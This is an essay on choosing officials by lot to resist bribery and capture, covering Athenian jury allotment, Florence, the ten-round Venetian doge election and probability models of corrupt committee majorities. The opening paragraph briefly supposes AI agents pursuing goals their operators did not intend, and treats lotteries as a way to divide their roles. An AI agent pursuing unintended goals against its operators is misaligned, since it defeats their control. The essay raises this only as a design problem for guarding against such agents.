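# Choosing by lot to prevent corruption: from Athenian courts to AI agents

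## How a lottery can block corruption, and what it cannot block

Sortition means choosing people for an office or task by lot. Classical Athens filled nearly all its public offices this way, and several Italian city republics used it in the late Middle Ages and the Renaissance. Courts in many countries still use it to find jurors. Some computer networks now draw committees by lot, and the same method could divide roles and powers among AI agents, some of which may pursue goals their operators did not intend. Defenders of sortition have argued that it gives citizens an equal chance to serve, or that it produces bodies that resemble the population. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, count eight such benefits and rank the prevention of corruption and domination as the strongest.

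Bribery is paying or favouring an office-holder in return for a particular decision. Capture is lasting control of an institution by a group that uses it for its own ends. A family that fills every committee in a city with its relatives has captured the city even if it bribes no one. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses "capture" and "corruption" interchangeably for the ways in which wealthy and powerful people bend public policy to their advantage. The distinction between bribery and capture still matters here because a lottery affects them in different ways.

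Every lottery for office has a pool of people to choose from and a draw that selects among them at random, using balls, slips of paper, dice or software. Random assignment, which is closely related to sortition, uses a lottery to decide which existing office-holders handle which cases, firms or tasks.

### Whom to bribe

A briber needs to know whom to pay. Suppose a city names nine tax commissioners in January, and they rule on a merchant's case in June. The merchant has five months to bribe five of them. If the city instead draws the nine by lot from a list of a thousand citizens on the morning of the hearing, a merchant who wants to fix the result beforehand must bribe five hundred people to have an even chance of controlling a majority. Nearly all of that money goes to citizens who will never hear the case, and any of the five hundred might reveal the scheme.

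A lottery counters capture by taking control of appointments away from patrons. A patron who controls appointments can promise posts to followers and demand favors later. If a lottery fills the posts, he can't make that promise, and whoever is selected doesn't owe him a favor for the appointment.

The philosopher Jon Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, describes how fourteenth-century Florence used a lottery to choose its government, the Signoria. Every two months the city drew new members from bags of names that a committee had approved, sometimes years earlier. Because nobody knew who would hold office when, no faction could influence or bribe future office-holders, and the guilds gained some protection against a powerful oligarchy.

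A lottery blocks corruption by keeping people from knowing who will be chosen, which doesn't require equal chances. Elster points out that a jury draw must actually be random to give every citizen the same chance of serving, but that to stop bribes and threats, it is enough that nobody can tell who will serve. A biased draw still works against a briber who is unaware of the bias, but even a perfectly fair draw is no use if a clerk leaks the result a week early.

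### Shutting out reasons, good and bad

In *The Political Potential of Sortition*, Oliver Dowlen (2008) argues that the defining feature of all lotteries is a "blind break", a stage in the middle of the procedure that excludes all rational activity. People reason before it, when they decide who may enter and how many places there are, and again once they have the result. During the break, nobody's judgement or money can affect the outcome. Dowlen calls this "arational", meaning that it involves no reasoning at all, rather than bad reasoning. In *Sorting Out Sortition*, Dowlen (2009) argues that the main political use of this property is to protect the selection of officers from people who would subvert it for private or partisan ends, whether a single would-be tyrant or competing factions.

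In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Peter Stone gives an account close to Dowlen's, and the two agree about corruption. Stone holds that lotteries make sense to the extent that it matters to keep reasons out of a decision, and he calls the result a "sanitizing effect". Bribes, family ties and party loyalty are all reasons for choosing one person over another, and a lottery prevents any of them from affecting the choice. Stone and Dowlen disagree about assemblies that use a lottery to resemble the population. Stone thinks such assemblies use the essential property of the lot, while Dowlen thinks they barely do.

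A lottery excludes good reasons along with bad ones. Drawing a treasurer by lot prevents anyone from bribing the city to appoint a thief, but it also prevents the city from preferring a candidate who knows how to keep accounts. Stone argues that a lottery is worth using where bad reasons are more likely than good ones to drive the choice. Adrian Vermeule (2012), reviewing Stone's book in *Perspectives on Politics*, finds this plausible but notes that whether it favours a lottery in a given case depends on how corrupt the alternative would be and how much skill the post demands. The Athenians seem to have made a similar calculation, because they elected their generals. Vermeule also suggests a motive that Stone leaves out. People who disagree about what counts as a good reason, with some favouring merit and others need, may all accept a lottery as their second choice. He leaves open whether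 this explains Athens better than fear of corruption does.

Alexandra Cirone (2020) argues in *Lotteries in Political Selection* that politics benefits from people who invest in expertise, and that the uncertainty of a lottery may discourage such people over time. One common remedy is a mixed system, which combines the lot with voting or screening. For example, a panel might test candidates for competence and then draw among those who pass. This restores some good reasons for choosing one person over another, but it also lets anyone who can influence the panel affect who is selected.

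### Three points of attack

A lottery excludes human choice only at the moment of selection. Someone who wants a corrupt decision can still try to influence who is in the pool, how officials conduct the draw, and what happens between the draw and the decision.

The way to corrupt a lottery that is hardest to notice is to control who is in the pool. The Medici, the banking family that came to dominate Florence, kept the city's lottery going but managed whose names went into the bags. A pool can also be skewed without anyone intending it. Delannoi and colleagues warn that when a lottery draws only on volunteers, a small group with unusual views may be heavily over-represented because its members are keener to serve. Elster describes a court case from Atlantic City, New Jersey, where the jury list held about 180,000 names although only 130,000 people were of the right age, so almost 40 per cent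 of them had a double chance of selection. He reports no bribery there, but a clerk who could add duplicates to such a list could raise friends' chances of selection, and the draw itself would still look fair.

People have rigged the draw itself since ancient times. In Elster's telling, Darius and his rivals for the Persian throne agreed that the empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at an appointed place. Darius had already taken his horse there with a mare, and it neighed first. Incompetence can also produce patterns that a briber could spot and use. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, almost certainly because nobody had mixed the capsules well enough. Bagg thinks cheating at this stage is especially difficult because lotteries are so simple and easy to observe.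 That seems right for balls drawn from an urn in front of a crowd, but less obviously right for software, where onlookers see only the result.

A lottery stops protecting against bribery once the names of those selected are known. The merchant can then buy a majority of nine commissioners with five bribes, whether they were drawn by lot or appointed. Stone concedes that the protection does not last once officials are "identified and reachable", in a passage quoted by a review of his book on the blog *Equality by Lot*. Delannoi and colleagues claim that sortition can prevent bribes and threats, provided that those selected take office immediately and that someone either sequesters them or controls and monitors access to them. Trial juries can meet those conditions, and Athens came close when it began assigning jurors to courts on the morning of the hearing, but a legislator who serves for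 years cannot meet them. The *Equality by Lot* reviewer concludes that a drawn legislature should only vote, and do so in secret, a process he considers closed to corruption. Secrecy stops a briber from checking how each member voted, but he can still promise to pay every member if the vote goes his way.

### How many corrupt members a committee will have

Even if nobody rigs the list or the draw, and nobody corrupts the members afterwards, some people in the pool may already be corrupt, and the lottery will sometimes pick them. How often this gives them control can be calculated by counting the possible draws.

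Let the pool contain $N$ people, of whom $K$ are corrupt, and let the city draw a committee of $n$. The number of corrupt members, $X$, follows what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The bottom line counts all the committees that the city could draw. The top line counts those with exactly $k$ corrupt members: the ways of picking $k$ people from the corrupt part of the pool, times the ways of picking the rest from the honest part. When the pool is much larger than the committee, removing one person hardly changes the mix, and the simpler binomial formula comes close enough, with $p=K/N$ as the corrupt share:

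$$P(X=k)\approx\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 10 per cent of the people in a large pool are corrupt, a single official drawn by lot has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. A committee of nine drawn from the same pool has a corrupt majority if five or more members are corrupt. Summing the binomial probabilities for five to nine corrupt members gives a chance of about 0.09 per cent, or roughly one draw in 1,100. The chance is lower in a small pool, because each corrupt person drawn leaves fewer behind. With 10 corrupt people in a pool of 100, it is about 0.035 per cent.

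The protection weakens quickly as the pool becomes more corrupt. If 30 per cent of the pool is corrupt, corrupt members will control the committee of nine about 9.9 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance that corrupt members have enough votes to force a decision when the committee is drawn from a large pool.

| Corrupt share of the pool | One official | Committee of 3, majority | Committee of 9, majority | Committee of 21, majority | Committee of 9, seven votes needed |
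|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 82.6% | 23.2% |

Enlarging the committee helps as long as corrupt people are a minority of the pool. In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) study a scheme in which juries drawn by lot settle disputes over the truth of online content. They show that if the share $p$ of colluders in the pool is below one half, the chance that colluders form a majority of a jury of $n$ people is at most $\exp[-2n(\tfrac{1}{2}-p)^2]$, which shrinks exponentially as the jury grows. The bound is loose. For nine jurors and a 10 per cent share of colluders, it is 5.6 per cent, about sixty times the true figure, so it is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for choosing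 a jury size.

When more than half of the pool is corrupt, a larger committee is more likely to have a corrupt majority, because a large sample tends to resemble its pool. If 60 per cent of the pool is corrupt, a city would do better to draw one official, who has a 40 per cent chance of being honest, than a committee of 21, which has only about a 17 per cent chance of an honest majority. Delannoi and colleagues accept that sortition can do nothing when most of the population wants office for corrupt purposes, and that other institutions would have to deal with the problem.

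A supermajority rule makes it harder for corrupt members to force a decision but easier for them to block one. Suppose a committee of nine is drawn by lot from a pool that is 30 per cent corrupt. If a decision needs five votes, the draw produces enough corrupt members to force one 9.9 per cent of the time. Requiring seven votes reduces that to 0.4 per cent, but it also lets any three members block a decision, and the draw produces three or more corrupt members about 54 per cent of the time. The rule therefore suits a committee where the main danger is a corrupt action, such as awarding a contract. It suits a criminal court badly if conviction needs seven votes and the defendant is the one paying bribes.

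### The temptations of office

The formula covers only people who were corrupt before the draw, not those who become corrupt in office. A lottery also does not make public money harder to steal or a favourable ruling less valuable to those seeking it.

Landa and Pevnick argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that choosing legislators by lot may make corruption worse. Elected officials who sell decisions risk losing re-election, but people drawn by lot leave office however they behave, so they have less to lose. A trade group known for giving former legislators lucrative jobs could gain influence over them without handing over cash.

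Leonardo Bruni, writing in Florence in the early fifteenth century, granted that the lot had calmed the city's electoral struggles, but he objected that it "extinguishes any motivation for prudent conduct". He thought men would be more careful how they lived if they had to compete openly for votes. Elster explains that once a man's name was in the bag, nothing he did could change his odds of being drawn.

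Bagg, who wants juries chosen by lot to review officials' rulings, argues that officials who hope for another term, a promotion or a job in industry are open to pressure from anyone who can help or hinder them. This pressure is subtle and hard to prove. A citizen called up for a few days has no political career to protect. Interested parties can still try cash or threats, but those are easier for the police to detect.

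Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how long people serve and how much they decide. Landa and Pevnick consider a legislature with power over everything, whose members would be worth trying to influence for years, while Bagg considers a panel that answers one narrow question and then disbands. Short terms and limits on repeat service (rotation) make an institution more like Bagg's panel, but Landa and Pevnick reply that members of a short-lived legislature would depend on permanent civil servants, who could then capture it. They describe their comparison as primarily theoretical, since no country today governs itself by lot and nobody can measure how often legislators in such a system would sell their votes.

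## Athens: jurors and officials drawn by lot

Athens governed itself largely by lot for more than a century after the 460s BC. It used lots to choose the 500 members of its Council, several hundred other officials, and its jurors. *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or, as some scholars think, by one of his pupils, describes the system as it worked in about 330 BC. Its last chapters follow the jurors through a day in court in detail.

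### A day in court

In Athens, a private suit over up to 1,000 drachmas went to 201 jurors and a larger one to 401, while most public cases went to about 500. A magistrate presided, but the jurors alone decided the verdict, by majority vote. According to Lanni's *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (2026), the city drew 6,000 men by lot each year, probably from volunteers among the male citizens aged thirty or over. On a court day, any of the 6,000 who wanted to serve could turn up, but a seat was not guaranteed. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen estimated that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors a day, on 175 to 225 days a year.

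Every citizen belonged to one of ten tribes, and each tribe had its own entrance to the courts. A juror brought a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (the village or city district that had enrolled him as a citizen) and one of the first ten letters of the Greek alphabet. The letters divided each tribe's jurors into ten sections of roughly equal size. Ten chests stood at each entrance, one for each letter, and the juror dropped his ticket into the chest marked with his letter.

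An attendant shook the chests, and the archon in charge, one of the city's senior magistrates, drew a ticket from each. Each man whose ticket he drew became the ticket-hanger for his section and slotted its tickets, one above another, into a column of the allotment machine, or *kleroterion*. Aristotle explains that the city chose the ticket-hanger by lot because a permanent one might tamper with the results.

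Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, tells how the American archaeologist Sterling Dow worked out that the *kleroterion* was a machine for drawing lots. Scholars had thought the word meant a room where lots were drawn. Dow connected it with some puzzling marble blocks cut with columns of slots, and realised that the slots held tickets. Officials filled a tube running down the side of the block with black and white dice, which they let out at the bottom one at a time.

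Each machine had five columns, so a row held five tickets, one from each of five sections. If the die for a row was white, all five men served, and if it was black, they went home. The archon put in one white die for every five jurors he needed. If 100 tickets filled twenty rows and the courts wanted 50 jurors from that machine, he used ten white dice and ten black. A dishonest ticket-hanger could choose the row for a friend's ticket, but he couldn't know the colour of that row's die in advance.

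The men selected as jurors still didn't know which court they would sit in. Each drew from a jar a counter marked with the letter of one of the day's courts. He showed it to the archon, who dropped the juror's ticket into a chest bound for that court. According to Aristotle, this kept jurors from choosing their own court and made it impossible for anyone to pack a court with jurors of his choice.

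A juror assigned to one court by lot might still enter another to judge a friend's case. An attendant therefore gave him a staff matching the colour painted over his own court's door, which made him easy to spot in the wrong one. Officials at his assigned court had already received his ticket, which they used at the end of the day to call him by name and pay him three obols. A day's wage was then nine to fifteen obols.

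The city assigned magistrates to courts only after the courts were full. Two officials, themselves picked by lot, put dice in the courts' colours into one box and dice with the magistrates' names into another, and a crier announced the pairs as they were drawn. Magistrates brought their own cases with them, so nobody knew before the draw which jury would hear a litigant. The presiding magistrate then drew one juror's ticket from each of the ten tribes and picked five of those jurors at random, so nobody could improperly influence them beforehand. One of the five ran the water-clock that timed the speeches, and the other four counted the votes.

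The jurors voted in secret, so a briber could not check how they had voted. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He hid the stems in his hand and dropped the ballot that counted into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one.

### Overlapping draws

Edwin Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, finds this procedure puzzling because its three or four stages of random selection, all supposedly there to thwart dishonesty, look redundant. Nobody recorded how jurors got their letters. Dow assumed that the letters were random, but he then struggled to explain why there were five columns. If the Athenians were willing to draw men in blocks to save time, ten columns would have saved more.

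Carawan argues that the letters stood for places. Each tribe combined three areas, one in the city, one on the coast and one inland. He proposes that local centres gave out the letters by deme, so that any row of five included at least one man from each area. If so, the rows served to balance the regions on a jury and had little to do with bribery. The evidence is slender. It includes a speech of 348 BC in which a litigant assumes that two brothers with the same name, from the same deme, would carry identical tickets.

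Some of the overlap also makes sense as a precaution. If jurors could have chosen their own courts, the late draw of magistrates would still have hidden which case each court would hear. But if an official had leaked or fixed that draw, a litigant's friends could have packed the right court. Because the counters also assigned jurors to courts at random, the litigant would have had to corrupt both draws. The counters also guarded against collusion among the ticket-hangers. Five of them working together could have put five friends in one row, but they could not have kept those friends together afterwards. The classicist Victor Bers has stressed the ritual character of these long sessions, which would be another reason for having more steps than security required.

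### How the court draw developed

Earlier methods made juries much easier to predict. Lanni writes that in the fifth century jurors lined up at the courts and took seats in order of arrival until the benches were full. Anyone who wanted to pack a jury could get his friends there early. Carawan thinks the city also assigned groups of jurors to particular courts for long periods. He relies on Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* (422 BC), in which the chorus of elderly jurors are old war comrades from the same neighbourhood. Under such an arrangement, a litigant facing 501 jurors had to bribe 251 of them to secure a majority, and he could find out who the jurors were.

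According to Aristotle, the general Anytus was the first man to bribe a jury, when he stood trial for losing the fortress of Pylos in about 409 BC. *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (Taylor, 2007) pairs this case with a speech from the early fourth century in which Lysias accuses a man named Ergocles of bribing a jury.

According to Carawan's reconstruction, Athens was using two lotteries by the 390s. Local centres held an annual draw to decide who would serve, and gave each man chosen a letter. On court days, officials in the agora, the central square, drew lots to match letters with courts, and everyone with the same letter went to the same court. Jurors soon found a way round this. In Aristophanes' *Wealth*, from 388 BC, a slave jokes that regular jurors are all keen to be registered under many letters. A man with several letters could wait for the draw and then use whichever one got him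 a seat, or took him to a case where somebody was offering bribes.

Athens introduced bronze tickets around 378 BC, but people could still acquire or forge spares. Around 370 the city seems to have moved the allotment machines from the local centres to the agora, where jurors had to present themselves in an area set aside for their part of the tribe. Even a man with several tickets now had to enter the draw with his proper section. Aristophanes had imagined the move as a joke twenty years earlier in *Assembly of Women*, where the heroine Praxagora sets up the machines in the agora and uses them to allot every citizen a place at dinner.

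Carawan infers most of these stages from comedy, so the sequence is less certain than the procedure of 330 BC. The surviving machines don't help establish it. Papazarkadas notes in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures* that most of them date from the Hellenistic period, after Alexander the Great, and that only one has a firm date, 162/1 BC. Demont thinks the fourth-century machines were probably wooden.

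If Carawan's dates are right, Anytus and Ergocles both came to trial before the machines were introduced in the agora. That fits the idea that the daily draw made juries harder to bribe, but two cases are weak evidence, and one of them is only a prosecutor's accusation. Bribery also remained a concern afterward. In the 340s the orator Aeschines still spoke of people bribing the Assembly and the courts, and in Aristotle's day the law still provided a public indictment for bribery.

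### Officials and the checks on them

The Council of 500 prepared the Assembly's business and supervised the other officials. Each tribe supplied fifty councillors, drawn by lot to serve for a year. Most magistrates were also drawn by lot, usually in boards of ten with one man from each tribe. One board guarded Athena's treasure, another leased out the silver mines and the right to collect taxes, and others inspected markets or checked weights and measures. The Assembly elected the ten generals and all other military officers. It also elected a few civilian officials whose work required special skill, including the treasurers of the military and festival funds and the superintendent of the water supply.

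Every official, whether drawn by lot or elected, had to pass a scrutiny before taking office. The nine archons faced one before the Council and another in court. The examiners asked a man who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family's shrines and tomb stood, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on campaign. They did not ask whether he could do the job. Then they invited accusers to come forward. If nobody did, one member used to cast a formal vote, but by Aristotle's day all the members voted, so that they could still reject a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers. The archons also swore not to accept gifts in connection with their duties, and to dedicate a golden statue if they did.

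In each tenth of the year, ten auditors drawn by lot from the Council checked the magistrates' accounts. Every official leaving office submitted his accounts to ten other auditors, also drawn by lot, who brought him before a court. If the jury convicted him of embezzlement or of taking bribes, he paid ten times the sum. Even if he passed, anyone could file a written complaint against him within three days with an examiner who sat in public during market hours.

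A man could serve two years on the Council but could hold any other civilian office only once. Military posts had no such limit, and Pericles was elected general fifteen times. Officials usually served on boards of ten, so anyone who bribed one member had to worry about the other nine. Officials also did much of their work in front of the Council. For instance, the receivers of public money divided the income among the magistrates one day, and the next day they read out the figures in the Council chamber and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing.

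Jurors faced almost none of this. Lanni points out that they gave no accounts and ran no risk of prosecution for their conduct in office, although bystanders and neighbours might berate them for a verdict. This may be why the Athenians took such care over the court draw, because they had few ways to deter jurors with later penalties and so had to stop anyone from influencing them before the trial.

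### Ways round the lot

The pool of candidates was the easiest part of the lottery for offices to corrupt. Athens once divided some magistracies among the demes, and Aristotle reports that the demes used to sell them. He doesn't say how. But Athens had at least 30,000 male citizens in 139 demes, or a couple of hundred per deme on average, and not all of them wanted office. If a deme had one post to fill, the few men who wanted it could agree to stand aside for whoever paid. The city responded by drawing these officials from the whole tribe, where a buyer had far more rivals to pay off.

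The demes still drew lots for two groups, the councillors and the dockyard guards. Taylor records that Aeschines accused Demosthenes of bribing fellow members of his deme not to stand for the Council, so that the lot would fall on him. Aeschines was a bitter enemy and may have invented the story, but he evidently expected an Athenian jury to find it plausible.

People could still wait until the draw was over and then try to influence whoever had been chosen. The Council used to judge the plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe that the city presented to Athena. Aristotle says that the city gave this work to a jury drawn by lot because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. Councillors and jurors were both chosen by lot, but councillors served for a year, which gave contractors time to get to know them, while nobody knew who the jurors would be until the morning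 they sat.

### Who served

Taylor has measured one effect of the lot, though not its effect on corruption. She counted how many known holders of several offices belonged to demes in or near the city, and compared that number with the number expected if office-holders had come evenly from the whole citizen body. She estimated each deme's population from its quota of Council seats. About a quarter of citizens belonged to the city demes.

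| Office | Method | Known holders | From city demes | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Election | 111 | 41 | 28 |
| Treasurers | Lot | 250 | 67 | 63 |
| Jurors | Lot | 73 | 17 | 18 |
| Council secretary, before 363 BC | Election | 63 | 24 | 16 |
| Council secretary, after 363 BC | Lot | 32 | 5 | 8 |

The gaps for the generals and the elected secretaries are so large that chance alone would produce them less than one time in twenty. The gaps for men drawn by lot are small enough to be accidental. The secretary, who kept the public records, is the most useful case because the work stayed much the same when the city switched from election to the lot. Men from the city demes fell from 38 per cent of known secretaries to 16 per cent. The lot may not explain the whole drop, since the city also lengthened the term from a tenth of a year to a full year and opened the post to citizens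 outside the Council. The change also had a drawback. Aristotle says that under the old system the city had elected its most distinguished and trustworthy men.

These figures are more relevant to capture than to bribery. Rich men with roots near the Assembly did well in elections, and the lot kept them from dominating the offices it filled. In a passage that Demont quotes, Hansen says the Athenians used the lot for this purpose, to make sure there would be no "captains of the ship of state".

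Comparing drawn with elected officials doesn't show whether the lot prevented bribery, because Taylor finds hardly any sign of vote-buying in Athenian elections either. She suggests that bribing enough of the Assembly to sway a show of hands was difficult, and that most elected posts weren't worth the expense. Isocrates did complain that the Athenians elected as generals the men most openly guilty of bribery, an offence that carried the death penalty. But the accusations in the surviving speeches mostly concern men who took money to address the Assembly, propose a decree or advise a course of action. A man could speak in the Assembly without holding office, so choosing officials by lot did not stop him from taking money to do so.

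Nobody can compare Athens with a similar city that filled the same posts without a lottery, and nobody counted bribes before and after the court draw changed. Athens also combined the lot with audits, short terms, huge juries and secret ballots, any of which could explain whatever honesty the city enjoyed. Malkin and Blok (2024) write more confidently in *Drawing Lots* that political lobbies had no room to work because nobody knew whom to influence or bribe. That fairly describes what the courts were trying to achieve by 330 BC, but it doesn't fit the Council, whose members served for a year.

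### What the lot was for

Athens may have begun to draw officials by lot for reasons other than preventing corruption. Malkin and Blok (2024) point out in *Greeks Drawing Lots* that no ancient source explains the decision. Greeks had long used lots to divide inheritances, war booty and land. Shortly after 594 BC, the lawgiver Solon had the city elect a group of wealthy candidates for archon and then draw lots among them. The Athenians dropped the lottery within a few years, revived it in 487 and began to extend it to a much wider pool after 462. Malkin and Blok conjecture that the aim, both under Solon and in 487, was to reduce competition within the elite. Equality between citizens became part of the justification later.

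In the nineteenth century the French historian Fustel de Coulanges argued that the lot expressed the will of the gods. James Headlam replied in 1891 that, whatever its origins, it had become a secular tool of democratic equality. Hansen went further and denied that any reliable source proved a religious origin. Demont disagrees, noting that the yearly draw for offices took place in the sanctuary of Theseus and that Plato, in the *Laws*, describes rule by lot as dear to the gods. He also cites an episode of 352/1 BC, when the Athenians could not decide whether to rent out some sacred land. They wrote the alternatives on two strips of tin, shuffled them, put one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar, and asked the oracle at Delphi which jar to follow.

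The Delphic episode is weak evidence about the lot for offices, because there the Athenians were openly consulting a god. Malkin and Blok treat lot oracles as a separate practice and hold that in other draws the gods presided without deciding the result. Buchstein (2015), in *Countering the "Democracy Thesis"*, says that no text from democratic Athens interprets a decision by lot as divine will and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody prosecuted critics of the lot for impiety. The scrutiny also counts against Demont's view, since a court could reject a man chosen by lot. Josine Blok (2025), reviewing Aaron Gebler's book on Greek lotteries, takes a middle position. She holds that nobody can establish a religious foundation for the practice, but that many cases reveal a belief in some divine influence.

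Buchstein is just as sceptical about equality as a reason for using the lot. Athenian oligarchs also used lotteries, and Pericles never mentions the lot in his speech praising the city's democracy, although Aristotle calls the lot democratic and election oligarchic in the *Politics*.

Taylor cites a passage of the *Politics* about the Greek city of Heraia, in Arcadia, which switched from electing its officials to choosing them by lot because of electoral intrigue. No evidence this direct survives for the Athenian magistracies. For the Athenian courts, however, Aristotle explains why the ticket-hanger, the juror's court, the presiding magistrate and the timekeeper were each drawn by lot. Each time, the reason is to keep people from knowing or arranging the result in advance.

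## Venice: ten rounds of lot and vote to elect a doge

The Republic of Venice elected its head of state, the doge, by alternating lotteries with votes. It adopted this procedure in 1268 and kept it, with minor changes, until the Republic fell in 1797. A doge served for life, and only nobles on the Great Council took part in choosing him. The council had 480 members when Venice created it in 1172 and later grew to more than 2,000.

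Athens picked most of its officials by lot, whereas Venice used the lot to pick electors, who then voted for the doge. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) describes a simpler version from 1178, in which the assembly elected four men, the four elected forty, and the forty elected the doge by majority. In 1229 the forty tied, so the city drew lots to settle the election and then raised the number of electors to 41.

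### The ten rounds

| Round | Method | Who is chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 council members | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 council members | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 council members | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 council members | 9 of 11 |
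| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Only council members aged thirty or over could enter the opening draw. It picked thirty of them, and a second draw reduced the thirty to nine. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that Venice didn't draw nine directly because 480 balls were too many for officials to mix properly in an urn, while thirty were much easier.

The nine men left after round two named forty others, each of whom needed the approval of at least seven of the nine. An elector could approve as many candidates as he liked, and if too few reached the threshold, the committee voted again. No family could have more than one member on any committee. According to Molinari's *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (2018), a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

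Mowbray and Gollmann noticed that electing a committee member always took the votes of three quarters of the electors, rounded up. This stopped two or three smaller factions from combining to outvote the largest one. The final vote needed only 25 of 41, or about 61 per cent. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that this agrees with a modern formula for how large a majority a vote should require. Under certain conditions on voters' preferences, a majority of that size yields a single winner and rules out cycles, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nobody in 1268 could have worked this out, but Mowbray and Gollmann think the nobles may have found a procedure they liked by trial and error, since they already ran much of the city's business through committees of various sizes, chosen by lot or election.

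### Why Venice used both

Because of the lots, anyone who wanted to bribe the 41 electors could not learn their names until round nine ended, and could not learn who would choose them until shortly before that.

The votes gave weight to what the nobles thought of the candidates. A man with wide support was likely to have more friends on each committee, so he had a better chance of winning. If Venice had drawn its doge by lot from the Great Council, there would have been no electors to bribe, but the city might have been stuck for life with a man almost no one wanted.

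The high thresholds also forced rivals to bargain. If neither of two factions had seven of the nine electors in round three, each could block the election until it won a concession. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that with 480 voters and two factions, this mutual veto was more likely than not once the smaller faction had 138 supporters, or 29 per cent. No doge's election ever stalled. Molinari warns that such rules can backfire where clans hate each other too much to make deals. Genoa, a maritime republic much like Venice but with stronger clans, more than once had to bring in an outside authority to keep order.

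One lottery followed by one vote would have given Venice some of the benefits of both. Mowbray and Gollmann built a model to find out what the other rounds added.

### Two factions and nine electors

In their model, the nobles belong to two factions, each with its own candidate, and nobody changes sides. Whenever a faction has enough electors on a committee to meet the approval threshold, it fills the next committee with its own members, as far as its numbers allow. If neither faction has enough, they split the next committee in proportion to their numbers on the current one. The final 41 elect whichever candidate has a majority among them. The model leaves out the limit of one member per family because the sizes of the families are unknown.

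If both factions have at least 43 members, the result depends on how the nine electors in round three are divided between them. A faction with at least seven of the nine names all forty members of the next committee. Every later lottery then draws only from that faction's men, so its candidate is certain to win. A faction with two or fewer of the nine is therefore certain to lose.

If a faction has between three and six of the nine electors, the outcome is still uncertain. With four, for example, it will have 17 or 18 members among the forty, and the lottery in round four could give it anywhere from none to all of the twelve seats. If it gets nine or more, it controls the election from then on. Mowbray and Gollmann worked through all these possibilities and found that a faction wins about 20 per cent of the time with three electors, 39 with four, 61 with five and 80 with six.

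### What a briber could buy

The same model can represent bribery, by treating everyone who takes a bribe as a loyal member of the briber's faction. If he has bought a share $q$ of a large electorate, his chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win})=\sum_{i=0}^{9}a_i\binom{9}{i}q^i(1-q)^{9-i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the chance of winning with $i$ of the nine electors bribed. The rest is the earlier committee formula for the chance that the draw picks $i$ bribed men.

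Suppose a briber has bought 30 per cent of the nobles and everyone else supports his rival. About 46 per cent of the time, he gets two or fewer of the nine electors and loses. He gets seven or more only 0.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining 53 per cent of elections, he gets between three and six, most often three. Weighting each case by his chance of winning from there gives him an 18.5 per cent chance of winning overall.

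The table compares this procedure with a simple majority vote of the whole electorate and with a system in which everyone writes down a name and the city draws one slip at random.

| Share of voters bribed | Simple majority | Doge's election | One slip drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 49% | 0% | 48.3% | 49% |
| 51% | 100% | 51.7% | 51% |
| 70% | 100% | 81.5% | 70% |
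| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

A briber who controls 70 per cent of the voters is sure to win a simple majority vote, but under the Venetian procedure he loses nearly one election in five. The procedure also gives a briber who controls only 30 per cent, and who could never win a majority vote, almost a one-in-five chance. The lot therefore helps against large-scale corruption but makes small-scale corruption somewhat more likely to succeed. Few Venetians could have afforded to bribe 70 per cent of the nobility, but Mowbray and Gollmann were thinking partly of computers that elect a leader, where one virus might infect most of the voters.

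Large factions were a more realistic danger in Venice, and a bribed voter and a loyal cousin count the same in the model. An alliance of families with the support of 70 per cent of the nobles would have won every majority vote, but it could not count on winning every doge's election. The lot also made it less attractive to keep an alliance small. Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that a winning doge shares a fixed reward among his supporters. Under simple majority, each supporter expects the most when the faction is barely over half the electorate, so its members have a reason to turn newcomers away. Under the Venetian procedure, the best size is 357 out of 480, or about three quarters.

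Molinari studied a simpler election, in which a lottery picks delegates from an assembly and the delegates vote once. She found that a few bribes affect the result less than they do when the whole assembly votes. If a direct vote requires a four-fifths majority, a faction with slightly less than a fifth of the assembly has no power. With slightly more than a fifth, it can block its opponents, and Molinari assumes that bargaining then gives its candidate about a 20 per cent chance of winning. One or two bribes can make that difference, so they are very valuable. When a lottery picks the voters, a faction's chance of winning rises smoothly with its size. In an evenly divided assembly of 100, one extra vote would decide a direct election by simple majority. If ten delegates drawn by lot vote instead, one extra supporter adds only two or three percentage points to his side's chances.

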